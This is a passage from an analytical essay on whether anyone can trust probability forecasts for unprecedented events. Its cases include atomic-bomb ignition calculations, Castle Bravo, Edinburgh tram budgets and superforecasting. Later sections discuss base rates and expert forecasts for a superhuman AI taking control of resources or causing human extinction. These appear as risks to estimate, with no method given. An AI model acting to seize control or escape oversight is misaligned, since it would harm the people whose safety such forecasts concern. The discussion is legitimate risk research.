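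Deutsch adds that a good explanation is hard to vary. The ancient Greeks attributed winter to the grief of the goddess Demeter while her daughter was in the underworld, but a storyteller could replace the grief with anger and explain a Greek winter just as well. Nobody can change much in the theory that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons and still get the European seasons right, so its success in Europe is a reason to trust it in Australia. Hume could still ask why the laws of physics should be the same in Australia, but he could ask that about any prediction.

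### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to use an explanation in this way, because they could not safely find the answer by experiment. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which would make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, examined the problem. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that J. Robert Oppenheimer discussed the danger with the physicist Arthur Compton that summer, and that both wanted further experiments to confirm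 that it was not real.

The fullest surviving calculation is a Los Alamos report from August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They reasoned that nuclear burning can spread through air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it, so they calculated both rates.

The rate of energy production depends on how often nitrogen nuclei collide, how often a collision leads to fusion and how much energy each fusion releases. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that every collision energetic enough to overcome the electrical repulsion between the nuclei would cause fusion. They also assumed that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most they thought a common reaction could give.

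Air loses energy mainly through its electrons. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes and cannot heat more nitrogen. At any given temperature of the nuclei, the electrons settle at a lower temperature, where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it. This balance determines the rate of loss.

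Konopinski, Marvin and Teller defined the safety factor as the rate of loss divided by the rate of production. Burning could spread only if this ratio fell below 1. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, an online essay that works through their report, puts the ratio in the thousands at lower energies and at 1.6 at its lowest. The minimum occurs when the nuclei are at about 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

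A margin of 1.6 would be alarming on its own, but no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a nuclear explosion heats the atmosphere to only a few million degrees. The hot region would also need a radius of about 57 metres, because the fast particles from each fusion would escape a smaller sphere before sharing their energy. By the online essay's estimate, the bomb in the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, fell short of heating such a sphere by a factor of about 100 million.

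The Trinity test took place on 16 July 1945, a year before this report, so the report cannot show what the physicists knew when they went ahead. But they had made similar calculations earlier. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) describes a check from early in the project that also assumed the highest fusion rates theoretically possible. At a temperature of 3 MeV, the reaction failed to sustain itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was 100 times the one the physicists had calculated for igniting deuterium, the proposed fuel for a hydrogen bomb, and even further above the temperature of a fission bomb.

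The physicists had no experimental figure for nitrogen fusion before the test. They didn't need one, because they only had to show that even the highest rate their theory allowed was too low to ignite the atmosphere. In the early 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction and found that it was less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. This measurement is better evidence for the argument than the atmosphere's survival, since nobody would have been alive to record its ignition.

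Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged uncertainty, including a "distant possibility that some other less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going. They warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They wanted more work done because their argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor. They also limited their reassurance to bombs not vastly more powerful than those then being considered.

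### Castle Bravo

Eight years later, Los Alamos made a much less successful prediction. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The yield was 15 megatons, equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's *Probing the Improbable* (2008) gives 4 to 8.

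The device used a new fuel containing lithium, which has two natural isotopes, lithium-6 and the much more common lithium-7. According to the usual account, which Ord and colleagues repeat, the designers understood the nuclear physics but left out of their model the lithium-7 reactions that turned out to supply most of the energy. But Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this explanation is false. They point out that physicists had long been interested in lithium-7 because separating out lithium-6 is expensive.

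The size of the error is undisputed. If the usual account is right, the designers had a sound theory but overlooked one of the causes it covered. If Bates and Chadwick are right, the designers properly accounted for lithium-7, and their best estimate was still less than half the true yield. In either case, tested physics did not guarantee a good forecast of what a new device would do.

The designers had also calculated the largest possible yield, and the actual yield did not exceed it. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, found that on 18 February Los Alamos sent the scientists running the test an upper limit they had requested, which allowed for a yield as large as 15 megatons. The organisers protected equipment according to the most probable yield and people according to the maximum. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already ordered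 in December 1953 that aircraft distances be based on his own estimate of the maximum, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented immediate deaths.

Radioactive fallout still reached inhabited atolls within hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the high yield made the contamination worse, but that Bravo would have contaminated the atolls even at its expected yield, because a 7-megaton test later in the series sent up a cloud of similar height and width. The organisers had plotted a sector of ocean where they thought dangerous fallout might land, and had made sure that it contained no inhabited islands. The upper limit on the yield was correct, but protecting the islanders also depended on forecasts of wind and falling debris, which were different problems.

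The two nuclear cases suggest that specialists' knowledge of causes is more dependable for setting a limit than for predicting an exact outcome. An overlooked reaction can easily double a best estimate. An error of that size would have eliminated the margin of 1.6 in the atmosphere calculation but barely affected the factor of 100 million. Outsiders who cannot follow the calculation can still ask specialists how large an error would overturn their conclusion.

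### Asteroids too large for anyone to have seen

Nobody has watched an asteroid strike cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate how often one should happen. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the method in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises. They extend that relationship to larger impacts, and separately estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe.

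Suppose, using invented numbers, that impacts above a certain energy happen once a year, and that each tenfold increase in energy makes them ten times rarer. Impacts 100,000 times as energetic are five tenfold increases away, so they should happen about once in 100,000 years. If each increase made impacts only eight times rarer, they would happen about once in 33,000 years. An error in the observed pattern grows with every step beyond the data, but here it changes the result by a factor of three, which would be acceptable for many decisions.

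Scientists have a reason to extend the pattern, because large and small asteroids obey the same law of gravity. Ord and colleagues explain that astronomers can also combine the theory of gravity with a particular asteroid's observed position and velocity to estimate the chance that it will hit the Earth.

Similar arithmetic is much less reliable where the causes are poorly understood. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which treats the pandemic as the result of an infection in a laboratory and a failure of biosecurity. Each of those events is easier to study than the pandemic, but the two estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. Splitting an unprecedented event into familiar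 parts therefore helps only if people can estimate the parts and know how they fit together.

### When the argument itself is wrong

The main objection to trusting specialists' knowledge of causes is that they may have made a mistake, and that their own calculation leaves this possibility out. Ord and colleagues ask what a reader should believe when a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, the report gives the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Let *X* stand for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument's being sound. The overall probability is then

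P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

where P(*X*|*A*) means the probability of *X* given *A*. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then

P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so the specialists could refine their one-in-a-billion estimate for years without changing the overall figure much.

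One in a thousand is probably a generous figure for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if they all received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers never reach the point of retraction. Ord and colleagues also separate the places where a flaw can hide:

- The theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old from the way it loses heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay also warms it. Ernest Rutherford had a similar gap in his knowledge when he dismissed atomic power in 1933, five years before the discovery of nuclear fission.
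- The theory may be adequate but the model built on it may leave something out, which is how Ord and colleagues classify Castle Bravo.
- The calculation may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

These mistakes also happen in arguments about catastrophe. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

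The physicists had argued that the collider was safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the stars. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this argument was flawed, because human beings could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, even if most planets did not. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. The original conclusion was right, but the experts had not noticed the flaw in their argument for it.

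Some physicists have quoted much smaller probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would produce a disastrous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that number as an overall probability. An outsider can reasonably conclude that the risk is very low, but not that it is close to 10⁻⁴⁰.

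Specialists can partly answer the objection by adding independent arguments, so that the conclusion fails only if all of them fail. Ord and colleagues praise a paper on black holes by Steven Giddings and Mangano for doing this. Giddings and Mangano first argue that any such black hole would decay almost at once. If that is wrong, they argue, black holes that don't decay should also keep their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that the Earth would have stopped. If that is wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

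The objection therefore limits how much confidence specialists can justify, but does not show that their knowledge is useless for new cases. It also makes the track record relevant again, because to estimate P(*A*), an outsider has to consider how often past arguments of this kind have turned out to be wrong.

### Whether AI forecasts meet the standard

Specialists have earned this kind of trust if others have tested their theory on the causes that will operate in the new case, and if their conclusion would hold even with a mistake in the model. They also need something they can check along the way, such as small impacts or a laboratory measurement. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that scientists test a model of rare disasters by seeing whether it predicts the right number of smaller, more common ones.

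Some questions about AI meet this standard. For example, engineers can calculate how much electricity a new data centre will use, even if it is larger than any before it. Forecasts of what future systems will be able to do, or how they will behave, do not meet it because they depend on technological progress and governance. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a model of these comparable to the one for asteroids. Deutsch gives a further reason for caution. He argues that nobody can predict the content of knowledge people have yet to create, and he calls attempts to do so prophecy. A forecast of AI capabilities many years ahead is partly a forecast of what researchers will discover.

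People often compare AI with the first atomic bomb. The OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao did so in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026 in which AI company employees asked for help in slowing automated AI development. Zhao wrote that Manhattan Project scientists had feared igniting the atmosphere and gone ahead with their test anyway. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* replies that the physicists had already ruled the danger out by calculation. This correction makes the comparison more worrying for AI, because the physicists could calculate a worst case from well-tested physics, while AI developers have no equivalent calculation for how a much more capable system would behave.

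*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is only a difference of degree. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger also had no large statistical trials, and people who manage risks often have to use imprecise and contested judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to listen to AI specialists' warnings, but not to treat their probabilities as if they came from a tested theory. The Challenger engineers could at least examine eroded seals from earlier flights of the same machine.

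The formula for flawed arguments requires an estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. Suppose an AI specialist's argument implies a 10% chance of catastrophe, and an outsider thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% when the argument is unsound, the overall chance is 5.5%. If it is 30%, the overall chance is 20%. The specialist's argument gives the outsider no basis for choosing between 1% and 30%, so the outsider needs another source, and many forecasters would start with past cases.

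## The view that past cases still guide forecasts of new events

In early 2015 Greece's new government was in a standoff with its creditors, and forecasters had to estimate how likely the country was to leave the euro, which no member had ever done. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner use the standoff in *Superforecasting* (2015) to argue that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and that a forecaster can find comparisons even for an event that seems to have none. A forecaster could ask how often countries have abandoned a shared currency or a fixed exchange rate, how often governments close to default have settled with their creditors at the last minute, or how often parties elected on a promise to defy lenders have gone through with it. None of these groups matches the Greek case exactly, but each contains real events to count.

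On this view, specialists call an event unprecedented partly because they know many details that set it apart, and they build a story from them. Kahneman and Lovallo argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers have a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. A generalist who is practised at finding those statistics may therefore forecast better than a specialist who relies on a convincing story about the event.

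### The outside view

In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools, which had no such course. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. As Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox realised that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but no school ever used the book.

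Fox had given much the same estimate as everyone else. He knew how the other teams had done, but until Kahneman asked, he had not connected that knowledge with his own forecast. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later called this kind of estimate the inside view, meaning a forecast based on the details of the case itself. The outside view is a forecast based on the statistics of similar cases, which form a reference class. The frequency of an outcome within that class is its base rate.

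The outside view is especially useful for new events because a count of past outcomes reflects causes that the forecaster has never thought of, which a specialist's calculation leaves out. Divorces, illnesses and trouble with officials delayed the textbook, and nobody could have predicted any of them. But the other teams had unpredictable troubles too, and the figure of seven to ten years already included those delays.

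Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures "surely a fluke" and does not treat the textbook as evidence for the method. Flyvbjerg (2006) describes a better test of the idea in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. New college students predicted how well they would do compared with others in their subject, and on average expected to beat 84% of their peers. A second group answered questions about their own and their fellow students' entrance scores before predicting. Their average prediction was 20% lower, which was still too high but closer to what was possible.

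Both examples involve people who were too optimistic about themselves. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* therefore concludes only that past cases help to correct a known bias, not that extending past patterns is a good way to forecast in general. To answer that objection, supporters of the outside view need evidence from questions that don't concern the forecasters' own projects.

### Forecasting the cost of a tram

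The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which has three steps:

1. Collect past projects that resemble the new one. The class must be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough for the comparison to be fair.
2. Work out how the outcomes varied, for example how far each project went over budget.
3. Place the new project within that range, and move it up or down only if there is evidence that it differs from the others.

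The first practical use came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the budget for Edinburgh's proposed Tram Line 2. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, which made about £320 million. Arup used figures from a class of 46 completed rail projects. Half of these had gone over budget by no more than 40%, and four-fifths by no more than 57%. For a 50% chance of staying within budget, the tram therefore needed

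£255 million × 1.40 = £357 million

and for an 80% chance it needed

£255 million × 1.57 = £400 million

Arup concluded that the promoter's figure was too low, and it did not have to predict what in particular would go wrong in Edinburgh.

Flyvbjerg argues that the method helps most with projects that are new to the people running them but use well-known technology, because those people are likely to be especially optimistic. A tram in Edinburgh, for example, was unprecedented only in the sense that its planners had not built one before. He acknowledges that precedents are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past.

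### Superforecasters

The best evidence that generalists can forecast one-off events comes from a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Competing university teams gave probabilities for hundreds of political and economic questions, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and scored their forecasts. After each year, the project selected roughly the top 2% solely by accuracy, called them superforecasters and had them work together in small groups. Most of them were not specialists in the subjects they forecast.

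According to *Superforecasting*, the first superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.25 in the year that qualified them, compared with 0.37 for the other volunteers. Tetlock used a scale from 0 to 2. On the scale from 0 to 1, these scores are 0.125 and 0.185, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Some of that gap must have been luck, since the best scorers among 2,800 people will include some lucky ones. But the gap grew the next year, when luck alone would have made it disappear, and about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top group from one year to the next. Working with other good forecasters probably helped too, so the later scores do not measure individual talent alone.

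Over the whole tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than the other volunteers looking 100 days ahead. But nearly all the questions closed within a year. In Tetlock's earlier study, political experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance by about five years ahead, and the tournament could not show whether superforecasters would do better at that distance.

Superforecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. Tetlock's team tested a tutorial that taught this habit along with several others. It took about an hour to read and improved accuracy by roughly 10% over the following year. Many of the questions did not involve the forecasters' own plans, so these results are some evidence against the objection that the outside view only corrects wishful thinking.

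Superforecasters' scores are weaker evidence that generalists beat specialists, because they mainly show how superforecasters did against other volunteers, not against the leading authorities on each question. Superforecasters' skill at forecasting elections and treaties may also not carry over to a transformative technology.

### Which past cases to use

A forecaster looking for the base rate of an event usually finds several. As the philosopher Alan Hájek explains in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), every event belongs to many classes, and the same outcome can be common in one and rare in another. Past data can give a frequency for each class, but they can't be used to determine which class is the right one for the case at hand.

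The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. His chance of benefiting from living there is at most 10% if a forecaster groups him with the English, but 90% if the forecaster groups him with people who have tuberculosis. Both figures are correct for their classes. The forecaster could look only at English people with tuberculosis, but there may be very few on record. Taking Smith's age, diet and family history into account would narrow the class further, and if the forecaster included everything about him, the class would contain only Smith.

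Edinburgh's planners had the same problem with much better data. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, four classes appear to which somebody could reasonably have assigned the tram:

| Class | Past projects | What the class implied about cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light-rail schemes in Britain and Ireland | 7 | No overrun above 25% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3 | Add up to 44% |
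| Rail projects of all kinds | 46 | Add 57% for an 80% chance of staying within budget |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 13 | Add up to 66% |

In 2005 the planners chose the standard civil engineering class, reasoning that Britain had 40 years' experience of building light rail. All three projects in that class were roads. By 2007 they had stopped using a class and relied on their own list of risks, from which they calculated a 90% chance that a 15% allowance would be enough. The actual overrun was 52%. Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* reports that the line cost about £836 million, against an initial budget of £545 million, although it stopped short of its planned terminus.

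The seven light-rail schemes were the most similar to the Edinburgh tram, but they gave the most misleading of the four figures. Flyvbjerg and Budzier prefer the wider class of rail projects because overruns on light rail are statistically similar to those on other railways, so leaving those out discards useful information. Researchers can check this similarity because they have records of many finished projects, but for an event that has never happened, they have to choose a class without that check.

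### Base rates for a superhuman AI

In 2023 Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to find base rates for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is more capable than people at most things. One aim was to estimate the chance that it would cause human extinction. Another was to estimate the share of the resources now available to people that it would come to control. Freitas-Groff used four classes for the second question and calculated two kinds of average for each, looking 50 years ahead:

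| Class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly arrived intelligent species | Share of land, living matter and other resources they take over | 6% | 0.01% |
| Major inventions | How often they transform society | 14% | 9% |
| Governments and corporations | Their share of spending, jobs and assets | 20% | 29% |
| AI systems so far | Projected share of the economy | 31% | 56% |

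Freitas-Groff concluded that a reasonable starting estimate for AI's share is between 5% and 60%. The ends of that range are close to the 6% for intelligent species and the 56% for AI's share of the economy, so most of the width seems to come from the choice of class. The species figure is low because it includes intelligent animals other than humans, which have taken over very little. The economic figure is high because it extends estimates of how many work tasks machines could do. The two figures also measure different things, since a machine such as a factory robot can do a job without controlling what the job produces.

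Freitas-Groff stresses that these numbers are rough. The arithmetic average given for AI's share of the economy is lower than 34%, the smallest estimate that went into it, so it can't be a true average.

The forecaster's choices matter just as much within a single class. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest animals, died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant precedent for a superhuman AI, the base rate of extinction for a species is 50%. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The average for a great ape is therefore 50% divided by 8, or about 6%. For the roughly 450 primate species, it is 0.1%. A forecaster can defend any of these classes, even though all three rates are based on the same extinctions.

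Inventions raise a similar difficulty. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so Freitas-Groff used a relative of Laplace's rule of succession that adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the count. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, it gives the next one a probability of

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

Sorting past inventions into seven broad categories gives an estimate of about 6%, while counting 80 separate inventions gives 0.6%. Freitas-Groff's own estimates for this class covered almost exactly that range, all based on the same history.

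Experienced forecasters also disagree about which past cases to use for AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-run risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, quotes one team's explanation that some members extrapolated from the previous year or two of progress, while others started from about 75 years of AI research and its many over-optimistic predictions.

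*Foom Debate, Again* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who uses the term "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side keeps proposing a different comparison, and complains that the possible comparisons are unlimited. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate. Someone who expects AI to displace humanity, for example, probably gives a lot of weight to what humans did to other animals, and can then say why that is the right precedent. The exercise is useful because it makes people explain their reasons, but the base rates themselves leave a range so wide that a government could use it to justify very different policies.

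### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the next transition

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether past cases can guide forecasts of advanced AI at all. In *Friendliness Factors* and the blog posts that followed it, they agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. They disagreed about whether one hand-written AI would suddenly go from almost no power to more than everyone else. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

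Hanson started from the history of growth, in which he counted four shifts to faster growth: the appearance of animal brains, then humans, farming and industry. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that the world's output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years, and then about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution, which is 60 times as fast. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to three months. Taking the earlier transitions into account as well, Hanson suggested a doubling time of between a week and a month.

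Hanson's outside view led to a startling forecast, but not the one Yudkowsky feared, because farming and industry had changed whole economies without any single farm or factory taking over the world. Hanson's best argument was that his ideas had a track record. Thousands of researchers had spent decades applying the concepts of growth economics to many different cases, while Yudkowsky relied largely on his own concepts, which few others had tried. Hanson also denied that calling AI new could settle the matter, since everything is new in some way and what matters is whether the difference affects the answer.

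Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for problems like Kahneman's textbook, where the new case has the same kinds of causes as the old ones. He also accepted detailed calculation where people understand every part, as with the path of a Moon rocket. He thought neither method would work for something with new kinds of causes. In his view, people could at best reason loosely about those causes and draw only conclusions that the reasons strongly favoured.

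His main example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. Human engineers who all thought at roughly the same speed produced that trend. Yudkowsky argued that if minds running a million times faster took over the work, progress should speed up, however long the old trend had lasted. Laplace had made a similar point about changing the coin between throws. Yudkowsky added that Hanson also had to reason about causes, because he needed some theory of what drives growth to put brains, farms, factories and AI into one class.

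Hanson and Yudkowsky each partly conceded a weakness in their own argument. Hanson had only four past transitions to work from, and he gave a 25 to 50 percent chance that the series would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky could not think of a historical case in which loose reasoning about causes had competed with a trend. His method also yields conclusions such as "faster", with no way to turn them into a probability.

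People who study economic growth have the same disagreement. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one side argues that an AI-driven acceleration would fit the historical pattern, since growth also sped up after the beginnings of farming and industry. The other side warns that economists leave things out of their models, and that these omissions may start to matter in conditions far from those the models were meant to explain.

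Future events could support either Hanson or Yudkowsky. *Testing My Growth Model* gives Hanson's own test, which is that within a century or so, the economy should shift in less than five years to doubling every month or faster. If that happened across many competing companies and countries, it would be strong evidence for his choice of reference class. A century without such a shift would count against him. A sudden leap by one project that left everyone else behind would also count against him and support Yudkowsky, especially if the AI made decades' worth of technological progress in a short time. If AI systems took over most AI research and rival developers still stayed close together for years, Yudkowsky's forecast would look much worse.

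Yudkowsky and Hanson also made smaller predictions that people can check sooner. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores these and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, although the result depends on how much weight each topic gets. The predictions concerned developments that could come before superhuman AI, not the transition to it.

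## The view that no probability for an unprecedented event deserves trust

A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but if roughly the same share bursts every year, he can treat the loss as a fixed cost and add it to the price. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) contrasted this with a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can do some calculations, but too few past decisions resemble this one to show how often such judgements turn out well. Knight called the champagne maker's situation "risk" and the manufacturer's "uncertainty".

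On the fourth view, unprecedented events are uncertain in Knight's sense, so listeners have no good reason to trust anyone's probability for one.

### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

Knight distinguished three kinds of probability by how people arrive at them. People can calculate the chance of throwing a six with a perfect die without throwing it. The chance of a house fire can't be calculated that way, so insurers count fires among large groups of similar buildings. Knight called the third kind estimates, and thought people making them have no valid basis for grouping cases. A manufacturer forms an opinion about a new factory, then a second opinion about how far to trust the first, and may express the second as a fraction that looks like an insurer's probability but isn't based on a count of cases.

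Knight accepted that people can always find a class of similar cases if they interpret similarity loosely enough. He also noticed that they can group cases by who made the judgment instead of by the type of event. An employer who cannot say how often factory extensions succeed may still know how often a particular manager has been right, and Knight thought businesses relied on such knowledge to decide whom to hire and how much to pay. But he added that this knowledge covers a person's powers only "in a more or less defined field of prediction". A track record can therefore make up for a lack of precedents only if the new question is in the field where the person earned it.

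The British economist John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, also used "uncertainty" to mean more than not knowing something for sure. Roulette is not uncertain in this sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. His examples of what he did mean included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote that people have no scientific basis for calculating a probability in such cases: "We simply do not know."

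Keynes observed that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. They do this partly by adopting the opinion of everyone else, who may be better informed. But if everyone is copying everyone else, their shared opinion is based on very little and can change violently. Their agreement is no better evidence than agreement among the followers of Goldman's guru.

Keynes thought some opinions about an uncertain future are better than others. Dow (2019) explains in *Risk and uncertainty* that he believed people could still find grounds for belief by weighing arguments and combining several lines of reasoning. Superforecasters have since shown measurable skill at political and economic questions up to about a year ahead, although nobody can calculate those probabilities either. Anyone who holds the strict form of the fourth view therefore has to explain why such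 skill would not extend to unprecedented events.

### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor make that argument about human extinction caused by AI in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments using extinction forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, but not to people making the forecasts as an academic exercise or for private decisions. They argue that a liberal government must be able to explain why it limits people's freedom, and that citing a forecaster's 10% estimate doesn't explain it. They know of three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic.

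One way to estimate such a probability is induction from past cases. Forecasters have compared extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases answers the main questions for a forecaster, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's base rates support their argument, since the same extinctions of large animals gave a rate of 50% or 0.1% depending on the reference class.

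Even plentiful data may not help if the event lies too far beyond them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, which found that attacks become rarer in a regular way as the death toll rises. Extending that trend to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But the deadliest attacks in the data killed only thousands of people, and a slight downward bend in the trend would make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller.

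A forecaster could instead deduce a probability from a theory. Sherlock Holmes put the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he had deduced that the man was searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Physicists can deduce probabilities in a similar way from their theory of asteroids. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than those about asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the system.

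Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the remaining method, subjective judgement, is not really separate from the others, because a forecaster's intuition must draw on past cases, theory or both. In their view, giving a subjective probability only saves the forecaster from having to explain it.

People can have good judgement that they can't explain. Kahneman and Klein's nurses couldn't explain theirs, but blood tests later showed that they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends on whether anyone can check a forecaster's skill at judging extinction risks in a comparable way.

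### What forecasters said about extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the best exercise of its kind. Participants spent months debating in teams and writing out their reasons. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. A quarter of them gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave figures too close to zero to read on the organisers' graph.

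Hadshar reports the medians for earlier dates and for a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The organisers counted a human population below 5,000 as extinction.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
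| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of human extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, it is 200 times as high. The outcome in 2030 will provide almost no evidence about which group's forecast was better, because both expect humanity to survive.

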